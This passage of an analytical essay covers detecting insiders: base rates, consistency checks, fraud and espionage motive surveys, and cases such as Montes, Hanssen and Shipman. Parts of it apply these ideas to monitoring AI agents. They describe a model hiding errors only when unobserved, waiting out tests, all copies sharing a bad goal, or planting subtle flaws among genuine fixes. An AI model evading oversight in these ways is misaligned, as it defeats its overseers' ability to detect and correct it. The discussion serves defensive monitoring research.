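Ten years after Axelsson, Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why hardly anyone used anomaly detectors based on machine learning to protect real networks, despite all the research on them. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new. They added that errors have serious consequences in this field, that normal network traffic varies enormously, and that an operator can't tell from an alarm about abnormal activity whether it is an attack. They recommended that designers narrow the detector's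 scope and state clearly which threats it is for, which in the lemma's terms means saying more about $p_1$.

Some later work tries to use the alarms better. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. The potential gain is large. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 1,009 flagged sessions, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about eight bad sessions and one innocent one would remain. But errors are seldom independent. A colleague who sets off an alarm on Tuesday by backing up his work before a deadline will probably set off another on Wednesday. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones, which might at least reveal that many of them have the same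 cause.

### What a consistency check compares

A consistency check avoids the need for a record of normal behaviour by comparing the agent with itself. Let $f(x)$ be what the agent does in situation $x$, and let $T$ be a change to the situation that should make no difference. The agent passes if

$$f(x)=f(T(x))$$

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a broader definition. They write a check as a rule

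$$P(x_1,x_2,\ldots)\Rightarrow Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\ldots)$$

Here $P$ is a relation between situations, and $Q$ is a relation that the correct answers must have whenever $P$ holds. For example, the correct answer for the 100-metre world record in 2035 can't be a slower time than the correct answer for 2030. When a model's answers break such a rule, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

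The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change the score, but the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. They also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to forecast future events. Rewording a question changed the forecast probability by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. Another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo, made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

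These are mistakes, and there is no reason to think the chess program had a goal involving the board's orientation. To find misbehaviour, designers need a change that affects how bad agents behave but not how innocent ones do. Telling an agent that nobody is watching is a good candidate, as in the example of the two servers. Designers can make this comparison much more exactly with a model than with an employee, because they can run the model twice from the same starting point and change a single sentence.

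The likelihood ratio also applies to inconsistency. If 30% of bad agents and 3% of innocent ones act differently when they think they are alone, observing a difference multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. If innocent agents are just as inconsistent as bad ones, the odds do not change. Designers therefore need to measure how much innocent agents vary, including through randomness. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting question four times in identical words, they found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large consistency violations.

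The choice of $T$ is also an assumption about bad agents, and passing one check may be little indication that an agent would pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to one fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They call this only a small bit of evidence. The choice of situations also matters, since an automated search for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many failures in the chess program as random sampling.

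### Three blind spots

**Consistent misbehaviour.** An agent that behaves equally badly everywhere can pass consistency checks. Suppose a loan officer believes that people from one district never repay, and rejects them all, however they word their applications and whether or not his manager is in the room. A check that changed only the applicant's address would expose him, but only if somebody thought to run it. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was much more consistent in bail decisions than in forecasts, probably because it could apply simple rules to a few facts about each suspect. They point out that such decisions aren't necessarily correct.

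A cautious agent can pass too. If it can't tell whether anyone is watching, it may behave well in both versions of the test and wait for a situation that no tester could have staged. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might catch models that lie, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a liar who has to invent details, but less so for a model that always gives the same false answer.

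**Shared misbehaviour.** A company's thieves are usually a small minority, so their honest colleagues provide a useful baseline. But an AI company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if training gave that model a bad goal, every copy has it. Suppose a bad agent hides errors in 10% of its tasks and a good one in 0.1%. If one agent in a thousand is bad, that agent hides errors about 90 times as often as the average agent. If half are bad, each bad agent hides them only about twice as often as the average. If all are bad, they all match the average, and the comparison flags none of them. Comparing the model with its own past doesn't help either if it has had the goal since its release.

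The company could use an outside baseline, such as human workers or an older model from a different developer. But a new model will differ from these in many harmless ways, and each difference could cause a false alarm. A consistency check may do better here because it compares an agent only with itself. If all the copies hide errors only when they think nobody will check their work, testing one copy both when it expects a check and when it doesn't could be enough to reveal this.

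**Ordinary-looking misbehaviour.** Harmful behaviour can also consist of acts that are individually normal. Suppose a purchasing officer always chooses the same supplier, whose prices are slightly high but within the usual range. Each order falls where $p_0$ is high, so an anomaly detector scores it as safe. As Blanchard and colleagues note, a single bad case in such a region looks normal, but many can show up as an unexpected concentration. A year of orders might therefore reveal the officer's favouritism. A coding agent that plants one subtle flaw among hundreds of genuine fixes leaves no such pattern.

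If good and bad agents produce the same records with the same probabilities, the likelihood ratio is one everywhere and no detector can separate them. The only remedy is to record something else. For a language model, this could mean looking for unusual internal activations behind ordinary outputs, which researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection. For the purchasing officer, it could mean finding out who owns the supplier. An auditor would think of that only if she suspected him of wanting money for himself or his family. If the owner turns out to be his brother, she will have caught what the anomaly detector missed because she assumed a motive.

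## Surveys of caught fraudsters and spies

Auditors' ideas about dishonest employees, such as the assumption that they want money, come largely from interviews with offenders and surveys of past cases. These sources cover only people who were caught, and they rarely include honest people for comparison.

### Cressey and the fraud triangle

The best-known profile of a fraudster originated in prison interviews. Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, reported on about 125 inmates of three American prisons who had stolen money or property entrusted to them. He studied only people who had accepted their positions in good faith, so his findings don't cover anyone who took a job in order to steal.

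He published a fuller theory in 1953. As Moore and Pope summarise it in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises* (2026), an embezzler has a problem he feels unable to share and realises he could solve it by violating a trust. He then describes the theft to himself in a way that lets him still think of himself as trustworthy, for instance by saying that he is only borrowing the money.

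Cressey tried to find out where his subjects had picked up such excuses, but in at least 80% of cases neither he nor they could identify the source. He concluded that there was no practical way to use offenders' past exposure to these ideas in a formula for predicting who would steal. Their methods didn't set them apart either, since all but one said that anyone in the same position could have stolen just as easily. One accountant said that courses on detecting embezzlement had taught him how to do it.

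Later writers turned the theory into the *fraud triangle*, whose three sides are pressure, opportunity and rationalization. Tickner and Button (2021), in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*, point out that Cressey never used the term, and they trace two of the three factors to work by Svend Riemer in 1941. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants adopted the triangle in its auditing standard SAS 99 in 2002, and the International Federation of Accountants turned to it in 2006 (Lokanan, 2015, *Challenges to the fraud triangle*). Its supporters expect auditors to look for signs of pressure in a company's accounts, weak internal controls that provide an opportunity, and excuses that offenders might use.

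A fair amount of evidence supports the triangle as a description of fraud. Moore and Pope cite a review in which 32 of 33 studies supported at least one of its elements and 27 supported all three, although only 60% of the studies in another review were supportive. The evidence for the unshareable problem is weaker. In *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated Cressey's work with 25 men in federal prison. They found strong evidence that offenders rationalize, but about half of the men mentioned no unshareable problem.

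Critics object that Cressey interviewed only convicts. The reviews partly answer this objection because they don't depend on his interviews, but they don't show whether honest employees have the same pressures and excuses. Moore and Pope observe that people use the triangle to tell stories about frauds that have already happened, while its value for predicting and controlling behaviour is still very much in question. Evidence that most fraudsters were under pressure helps estimate the recall of a detector that looks for pressure, but not its false positive rate.

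Defenders can also broaden what counts as pressure. Lokanan lists gambling, drugs, unfair treatment at work and the wish to live like richer people, all found in the literature. A broader definition might cover many of the men who had no unshareable problem but, like any longer list of motives, it would also cover more honest staff. Cressey's narrower definition is also hard to use, because an employer is unlikely to see a problem that the employee is determined to hide.

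Unlike the other two sides, opportunity hardly depends on motive. A clerk who can both approve and send payments can steal to cover gambling debts or to punish her boss, and separating the two jobs makes both kinds of theft harder. Moore and Pope regard stronger internal controls as the model's main practical lesson, so the most usable part of the best-known theory of why people commit fraud may be the part that depends least on motive.

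### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that trains fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

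Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit exposed 15%, management review 13%, automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%, and external audit 2%. These are shares of the detected frauds, so they don't measure what fraction of all frauds each method catches. Automated monitoring might have a small share even if it catches most frauds at the few companies that use it well. It might also stop many frauds while they are small, and a survey of each examiner's largest case would tend to miss those.

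ACFE also asked whether the offender had shown any of 20 behavioural warning signs, or "red flags". The table gives the eight most common.

| Red flag | Share of offenders |
|---|---|
| Living beyond their means | 39% |
| Financial difficulties | 29% |
| Unusually close association with a vendor or customer | 17% |
| Control issues, unwillingness to share duties | 12% |
| Irritability, suspiciousness or defensiveness | 11% |
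| Bullying or intimidation | 11% |
| "Wheeler-dealer" attitude | 9% |
| Divorce or family problems | 9% |
| None of the 20 | 16% |

None of the other twelve signs applied to more than 8% of offenders. Living beyond one's means has been the most common red flag in every edition since ACFE began tracking them in 2008, but about 61% of these offenders did not live beyond their means, as far as the examiners knew. A wealth check would have missed most of them, even though ACFE defines occupational fraud as the misuse of a job for "personal enrichment". That definition leaves out employees who leak records out of conviction or wipe a database in anger, so the survey doesn't measure how common they are.

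The survey also includes no innocent employees, so it can't give the likelihood ratio for living beyond one's means or for any other sign. The finding that 84% of offenders showed at least one red flag is even harder to interpret, because a list of 20 signs gives everyone 20 chances to match. Suppose each sign applies to 5% of honest employees, independently of the others. Then 64% of honest employees would show at least one, so showing one would only slightly raise the odds that an employee is an offender.

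Hindsight probably inflates the offenders' figures as well. An examiner who knows that a manager stole half a million dollars is more likely to count his new boat as a warning sign than a colleague who saw it before the fraud was discovered. Some signs may also result from the fraud, such as a boat bought with the stolen money. Such signs can help to catch a thief, but only after the first theft.

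Even among people who steal for gain, the signs vary with the scheme. An unusually close relationship with a vendor or customer appeared in 29% of corruption cases, compared with 17% of all cases. Excessive pressure from within the organization appeared in 16% of financial statement fraud cases, compared with 5% of all cases. A detector tuned on the average fraudster would give too little weight to close vendor or customer relationships when looking for corruption, and to internal pressure when looking for financial statement fraud.

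### Why Americans spied

Counterintelligence has a counterpart to the fraud triangle, a list of motives known as MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. It began as one experienced officer's summary, but it can now be compared with data.

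The fullest public data come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. She grouped them by when they began and recorded each person's only or primary motive, using mainly public sources.

| Only or primary motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
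|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Money was the main motive for 44% of the first group, 63% of the second and 37% of the third. Herbig's summary gives lower figures of 41%, 45% and 28%, but those are shares of all the motives she recorded, and many people had several. The share who spied for money alone fell by a larger proportion, from 35% in the 1980s to 10% after 1990. A detector designed in 1989 around the spies of that decade would have targeted a type that soon became much rarer.

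Herbig suggests that divided loyalties grew partly because countries became more closely connected and more people with foreign ties held sensitive jobs. Part of the change is also in what counts as spying. She points out that her later cases include more leaks, export violations and other offences besides classic espionage, which fell from 94% of the first group to 78% of the last.

The ranking is also unstable. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in the previous edition of the study, 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990 had acted mainly from ideology or allegiance, and only ten mainly for money. In the 2017 edition, the most recent group had grown to 67 people and money was narrowly ahead. Herbig had warned in 2008 that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

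Even a spy who wants money may not have received any. Herbig had payment information for 50 of the people who began spying after 1990. Of these, 34 received nothing and only 12 received $10,000 or more, so a check for unexplained wealth would have found little in about three quarters of the cases. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted from conviction and didn't ask for payment. A check for debts might have found some of those still hoping to be paid, but probably not those who acted from conviction.

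### Spies and saboteurs in one model

If motives vary this much, designers could profile each kind of offender separately or look for what they have in common. Researchers from PERSEREC and from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, tried both in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006). They built one model of spies, another of insiders who set out to damage an organization's computer systems or harm particular people, and a third of what the two groups shared.

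The shared model of spying and sabotage has six main elements. Most spies and saboteurs had personal predispositions that raised their risk. In most cases, stressful events, including sanctions at work, contributed. Worrying behaviour was often visible before or during the crime. Many offenders did things on computers that could have alerted their employers. In many cases, the organization overlooked or ignored broken rules. Weak physical or electronic access controls made both crimes easier.

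The team concluded that the same safeguards might work against both. This seems most plausible for the last three elements, which barely depend on motive. A paid spy and an angry administrator may both use an account that should have been closed, and closing it stops either of them. Looking for predispositions and stress relies more on a theory of the offender, and would be less useful against a calm employee who has nothing against his employer but believes in a foreign cause.

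A shared model also loses any signal that only one group gives off. For example, a saboteur may cause damage that everyone notices the same morning, while a spy usually wants his employer to notice nothing for years. Separate models can use such differences, but only if their designers have thought of the right kinds of offender.

Neither approach gives a false positive rate. A model that fits every spy in a database can also fit many employees who are not spies. Band and colleagues based their models on known offenders, checked them against cases of sabotage and espionage, and called the results descriptive. They recommended research on how common the risk factors are in relation to insider crime, and said that a predictive model would need more data.

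### How a detector shapes the record

Surveys of caught offenders have a further problem if detectors that assume a motive helped to catch them. Suppose 1,000 employees across an industry steal data. Money motivates 300 of them, grievance 400 and ideology 300. Companies use a detector tuned to money, with these invented recall figures:

| Motive | Offenders | Recall | Caught | Share of those caught |
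|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 300 | 0.6 | 180 | 72% |
| Grievance | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 16% |
| Ideology | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 12% |

Grievance is the commonest motive, but a survey of the 250 people caught would find that nearly three quarters stole for money. In the notation of the recall formula, the share of caught offenders with motive $m$ is

$$s_m=\frac{p_m r_m}{R}$$

The survey measures $s_m$, while the designers of the next detector need $p_m$. The two are equal only if the detector has the same recall for every motive.

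Now suppose the companies read the survey and tune the detector more closely to money. Its recall rises to 0.8 for money and falls to 0.05 for the other two motives. It now catches 240 people who stole for money and 35 others, so money's share of the record rises to 87%. Total arrests rise from 250 to 275, which looks like a success even though the detector now misses 95% of the largest group of thieves.

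It is hard to say how far this has happened in practice. Formal detectors seem to have caught a smaller share of cases in the real surveys than in the example. ACFE attributes far more cases to tips than to automated monitoring. In Herbig's data, surveillance and tips make up roughly three fifths of the known methods of detection in each period, although the authorities often conceal how they caught a spy. She mentions financial analysis only as one of several less common methods, and only for people already under suspicion.

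But people who give tips also have theories about motive. A clerk who arrives in a sports car is more likely to attract a colleague's attention than one who reads files out of curiosity. Selling secrets is also risky because the seller has to find a buyer. Herbig records 18 cases in which an offer to sell information helped to expose a spy. A spy who acts out of belief and already knows whom he wants to help may never have to make such an offer. So spies motivated by money could be overrepresented among those caught even if agencies never checked bank accounts.

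Investigators and researchers can add to the bias when they decide afterwards what the motive was. Herbig's coders worked from written sources, and she calls their judgements about which motive mattered most "subjective and inexact". Sometimes the only evidence was what the spy said after getting caught, when he had reason to present himself well. After interviewing three spies who had wanted money, a psychiatrist she cites concluded that the underlying motive was usually a fear of failure. A coder could easily record greed as the motive of an angry officer who took a foreign government's cash, because the payments leave records and the anger may not.

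Random audits would help to correct the picture of offenders' motives. If the companies in the example thoroughly investigated a random tenth of their employees, they would expect to find about 30 thieves who wanted money, 40 with a grievance and 30 ideologues, which is the true mix. They could then compare those proportions with the proportions among the thieves their detector caught, and estimate how its recall varies with motive. ACFE asks its members both how each fraud was discovered and what the offender was like, so it could make a rougher comparison by checking whether offenders discovered by accident show the same red flags as those discovered by audits.

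If the companies knew the detector's recall for each motive, they could also correct the survey without audits by dividing the number caught with each motive by that recall. For example, dividing the 40 people with a grievance by 0.1 gives the original 400. This can't work for a motive on which the detector's recall is zero, because the record would contain no offenders with that motive whether there were none at large or a thousand.

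## Case histories of insiders whose motives did not fit

Surveys of caught offenders contain the least information about the people detectors are worst at catching. A few of these people have still come to light, and official inquiries have worked out in detail how they escaped detection. An inquiry into a single case can prove that a kind of failure is possible and trace how it happened, but it can't show how common that failure is, because governments order inquiries after disasters, not when a routine wealth check catches an embezzler.

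### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, an analyst at the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), lived in a modest condominium and said she would have refused any pay for spying. As a graduate student, she came to believe that US policy in Central America was killing innocent people. In December 1984, she had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence official and agreed to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. She joined DIA the next year and later spied to protect Cuba itself, which she thought the United States might invade. The FBI called her motive "pure ideology", as Kim (2023) reported around the time of her release from prison.

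DIA's routine checks focused mostly on other kinds of trouble. Each year, her supervisor had to certify that he knew of no reportable security problems, under a rule that emphasised alcohol abuse, money difficulties, brushes with the law, emotional problems, foreign contacts and drug use. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, her supervisors repeatedly certified that they had nothing to report. A senior DIA official later told The Washington Times that the usual indicators of unexplained affluence, money problems and criminal behaviour were absent. The Cubans had reimbursed her for travel and a laptop.

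Investigators gave ideology some attention. During her first background investigation as a DIA employee, in 1986, one official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. She answered, correctly, that a citizen had the right to disagree with her government. After her arrest, she said the interview had taught her to be more careful about voicing opinions, so the question may have made her views harder for later investigators to detect.

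The same investigation raised concerns about falsified information. Lying to a security investigator is suspicious almost regardless of motive, but officials couldn't agree whether it was a security matter or a personnel matter, and they took no formal action. In 1991, Montes admitted that she had misreported her past drug use. The reviewers had some doubts about her honesty, but the original deception was six years old and they renewed her access to secret material.

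The best chance to catch Montes early came in 1996. On 24 February, Cuban fighters shot down two planes belonging to a Cuban exile group, Brothers to the Rescue. The day before, Montes had arranged for US officials to meet representatives of a Washington think tank who had recently visited Cuba. After the shootdown, one of those representatives told the press that the US government shared the blame for it. A colleague found the timing suspicious. He also knew that Montes opposed US policy on Cuba, and he had heard that she took a phone call while working on the crisis at the Pentagon, became agitated and left early.

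He reported all this in April. A DIA special agent interviewed Montes in November and checked her account with other officials who knew about the meeting. They confirmed it, and the agent could not substantiate the colleague's suspicions. A regular reinvestigation that winter found nothing of concern either.

This looks like a blunder in hindsight, but it is hard to say what the agent should have concluded. Arranging a meeting about Cuba was normal for a Cuba analyst, and most of the students and professors at Montes's graduate school shared her view of US policy in Nicaragua. A detector tuned to ideology might have flagged her, but it would also have flagged many loyal analysts who had studied Latin America.

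Anomaly detection might not have done much better. Her job gave her a legitimate reason to read much of what she passed on, and her superiors thought she was an outstanding employee. The lack of any sign of wealth or unusual reading would have made her look less suspicious.

Montes was exposed by a search that started from the leak and worked backwards. By 1998, the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US government and had several clues, including possible travel to the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Investigators initially thought the spy probably worked at the CIA. In the autumn of 2000, DIA's own investigators learned of the search and realised that the clues fitted Montes. FBI agents arrested her a year later. One Defense Department official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

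Even then, the FBI at first rebuffed the DIA investigator Scott Carmichael because Montes did not match the demographic features it expected, Camp (2019) reports in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*. Men made up 93% of the Americans prosecuted for espionage since 1950. Camp warns against relying too heavily on such a profile, and a rough calculation supports her. If half the people with the relevant access were women, learning that a suspect is a woman would cut the odds of guilt to about a seventh of what they were. If fewer than half were women, the odds would fall by less. A few specific clues that fit the suspect and hardly anyone else could easily outweigh that reduction.

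Camp's account relies on the memoir of Carmichael, who was a party to the disagreement. The Inspector General's reviewers give another reason for the delay. DIA had no standard procedure for such inquiries, so its agents approached the FBI through informal contacts instead of sending a formal written referral that might have made it act sooner. Both explanations could be true.

### Robert Hanssen and the wrong agency

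The FBI had made a similar guess about where a spy worked when it searched for the mole who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents. Hanssen spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, on and off, from 1979 to 2001. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) found that the FBI decided early on that the mole was at the CIA and then spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. The FBI had information suggesting that the mole might be one of its own employees, but during the search it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one.

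This was mainly an assumption about the spy's employer, and no theory of motive would have corrected it. If investigators look only at CIA staff, they will miss every spy at the FBI, whether they are looking for greed, ideology or any other motive.

Hanssen's motives didn't fit a simple profile either. The reviewers describe a mixture of low self-esteem, a wish to show that he was cleverer than others, a lifelong fascination with spying, and money. But the money left traces. The Soviets paid him at least $500,000 in cash between 1985 and 1991, and he deposited large amounts of it in a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but the supervisor dismissed his concerns. The FBI never asked Hanssen to complete a financial disclosure form.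 He told the reviewers that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure.

A wealth check might well have caught Hanssen, even though greed doesn't fully explain his conduct. A motive-based detector can work when its designers are partly wrong about the motive, as long as the offender still produces the signal it looks for. A check that assumed no motive might also have worked. Hanssen made thousands of improper searches on the FBI's case database, and the reviewers concluded that an audit of them would have identified him as someone worth investigating. The database could record such searches, but the FBI rarely looked at the records.

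### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a young airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022, he shared classified information, including war briefings, with a group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The group included teenagers he had met through games. He wasn't selling the information, and no foreign government had recruited him. Members of the group told reporters that he was not a whistleblower and that he wanted to keep his friends informed and to impress them. Standard lists of motives include ego, but they probably weren't written with a case like this in mind.

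The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* summarises its Inspector General's finding that members of the unit knew the airman was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action. The investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing it. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, including the group and wing commanders.

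According to the Inspector General's full report, which the Air Force released in December 2023, supervisors caught Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and saw him taking notes. They told him to stop, but later saw him looking at such material again. A few people knew enough to be seriously worried but deliberately did not report everything, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that the leaks might have ended months earlier if any one of three members had come forward properly.

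Reading secrets that one doesn't need is a good signal because spies, leakers and the nosy all have to do it. Here people noticed the signal, but failed when they had to decide how serious it was. People naturally judge this by asking what the person could be up to, and a keen 20-year-old who is curious about the war in Ukraine doesn't look much like a spy. The Inspector General did not establish that his colleagues reasoned this way, and they may simply have wanted to spare him, or themselves, a lot of trouble. But whatever their reasons, a signal that doesn't depend on motive is of little use if the people who receive it apply their own theory of motive before passing it on.

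The unit's idea of normal behaviour had also shifted. It encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission, and the U.S. Air Force found that people confused having access to a classified system with needing to know what was on it. A technician who read intelligence reports therefore stood out less than he should have. Software that compared him with his colleagues would also have been less likely to flag him if many of them were reading such reports. A rule that flagged any technician who opened material unrelated to his job would have flagged him, but it might also have flagged much of the unit.

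No detector exposed Teixeira. Copies of the documents spread from his group to larger sites, newspapers reported on them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him about a week later. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### Harold Shipman and the death rates

Motive was even less help with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who spent most of his career in Hyde, near Manchester. A jury convicted him in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith found that he had killed at least 215, most of them elderly women, over more than twenty years. The inquiry never established why he killed them. It found no sign of a sexual motive, and he made no money from nearly all the deaths. Smith considered whether he had become addicted to killing, but Shipman never confessed, and he killed himself in prison in 2004.

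In March 1998, Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. She could raise this concern without a theory of his motive. The police investigated briefly and poorly, missed his old conviction for drug offences, and closed the case, after which he killed three more patients.

A few months later, a clumsily forged will left him the estate of his last victim, Kathleen Grundy. Her daughter, a solicitor, went to the police, and this time they arrested him, for the one killing in which he had an obvious financial motive.

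Could somebody have caught him from the numbers alone? David Spiegelhalter and colleagues examined this in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, a paper of 2003. The method is a running version of the likelihood ratio. It compares two hypotheses about a doctor: that his patients die at the expected rate, and that they die at, say, twice that rate. If deaths follow the usual model for counts of rare events (the Poisson distribution), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after several years is

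$$S=\sum_t\left(O_t\ln 2-E_t\right)$$

Here $O_t$ is the number of deaths in year $t$, and $E_t$ is the number expected given the patients' age and sex. The score $S$ rises with each death and falls with each expected death. The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ crosses a threshold.

Suppose a doctor's patients should have ten deaths a year but actually have twenty. Each year adds 20 × 0.693 − 10, or about 3.9 points, to the doctor's score. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 9.2, where the deaths are 10,000 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the normal one. This doctor reaches that threshold in the third year. A doctor with ten deaths a year loses about 3.1 points each year.

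Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that such a test, applied to Shipman's older patients, would have raised an alarm by the mid-1980s, more than a decade before his arrest and before he killed most of his victims. The calculation is retrospective, and nobody at the time routinely collected data on deaths among each doctor's patients. Still, it is a strong example of how a check that assumes no motive could have detected an offender whose motive remains unknown.

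Monitoring death rates would also have flagged innocent doctors. Chance would cause few of these errors because the threshold is so strict. A doctor whose patients die at the expected rate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever crossing it, so we should expect no more than three false alarms among 30,000 such doctors. A larger problem is that the expected rate may be wrong. A doctor who looks after several nursing homes will have many more deaths every year than the age and sex of his patients predict, so collecting more data will make him look more suspicious.

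Paul Aylin and colleagues tested a similar system on past records of about a thousand family doctors and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2003. Around thirty doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The others probably crossed it because of poor data or because they had many patients in nursing homes or hospices. In *The Art of Statistics*, Spiegelhalter describes one doctor whose death rate was even higher than Shipman's. He worked in a seaside town with many retired people and made an effort to help his patients die at home instead of in hospital.

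If a monitor flags thirty doctors in a thousand, a country with 30,000 would have about 900 to look into. That is tolerable only if the first step is to check each doctor's records and count the nursing homes they serve, rather than to call the police. Times of death could narrow the list further. In an official audit of Shipman's practice, published in 2001, Richard Baker found that Shipman's patients died unusually often in the early afternoon, when he made his home visits, while the deaths of other local doctors' patients were spread through the day. A doctor whose death rate was high because many patients lived in nursing homes would not show this pattern. Investigators can see that the pattern needs explaining without knowing why a doctor might kill, but they have to think of checking the times of death.

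### Lucia de Berk

The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, shows what can happen when people treat an anomaly as proof. In September 2001, a baby died unexpectedly at the children's hospital in The Hague where she worked. Colleagues had already remarked on how often she was present when patients died or needed resuscitation. The hospital reviewed past incidents and went to the police. In 2003, a court sentenced her to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven.

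An expert witness told the first court that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents was 1 in 342 million. Ronald Meester and colleagues examined this figure in a 2006 paper, *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse Lucia de B.* At the children's hospital, Lucia de B. worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts in the data, and all eight incidents happened on her shifts. If incidents fall on shifts at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 9 million. The expert adjusted for the number of nurses on that ward, then combined the result with figures from two other wards where she had worked to reach 1 in 342 million.

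The arithmetic for the eight incidents is correct, but the result depends on how people chose them. The hospital looked for suspicious events after it had begun to suspect de Berk, and an event seemed more suspicious if she was there. If eight equally serious events had taken place on other nurses' shifts, and nobody listed them because nobody suspected those nurses, she would have been present at eight incidents out of sixteen. The probability of being present at eight or more by chance is about 1 in 1,900. With dozens of nurses on a ward and thousands of wards in the world, a coincidence of that size will happen to some nurse fairly often.

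Another mistake was to multiply the probabilities from the three wards. If a nurse has an ordinary record, the chance of seeing at least as many incidents as she did might be 50% on each ward. After she has worked on twenty wards, the product is less than one in a million, so this method would make any nurse who changes jobs often enough look like a murderer. Proper ways of combining such results don't have this effect.

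The model also gave every nurse the same chance of an incident on every shift. But some nurses work more nights or look after sicker patients, and some are quicker to call for help. Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong showed that allowing for such differences and correcting the data could raise the probability from one in hundreds of millions to one in a few dozen.

Even a correct small probability would not have been the probability that de Berk was innocent. To estimate that, the court would have needed to compare it with the tiny chance that a nurse is a serial killer. Similarly, in the earlier calculations, most alarms are false because misbehaviour is rare. Deaths on the ward at the children's hospital also fell from seven in the three years before de Berk worked there to six in the three years when she did, which counted against the theory that she was murdering patients.

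The prosecution had no clear motive until it found one in her diary. On the day an elderly patient died, she had written about giving in to a compulsion. She said she meant reading tarot cards for patients, but the court took it to mean killing. The absence of a motive probably helped protect Shipman, who was guilty. In her case, investigators started with a statistical anomaly and then searched her diary for a motive that would fit it, which is easy to do with almost anyone's diary. The motive seemed to confirm the anomaly, but nobody would have read the entry that way without already suspecting her.

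The appeal court said its verdict did not rely on the statistical calculation. The court relied partly on medical evidence that de Berk had poisoned the baby, and then treated other deaths as more suspicious because of that one. But the doctors who judged those deaths knew about the cluster and de Berk. Experts later found that the baby had probably died naturally. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after more than six years in prison, where she had a stroke.

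*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, the Royal Statistical Society's 2022 guidance on such cases, advises investigators to involve independent statisticians early and to consider every plausible cause of a cluster, including changes in patients, staffing and record-keeping. The people who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty, and should apply the same criteria to all deaths in the period, including those that occurred when the suspect was off duty. The guidance also warns courts against confusing the probability of a coincidence with the probability of innocence.

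Precautions such as blind review of the records would make a detector slower and more expensive, but they wouldn't have protected Shipman. A blind review would still have shown the excess deaths among his patients, because that evidence, unlike the evidence against de Berk, did not depend on anyone's prior opinion of the accused.

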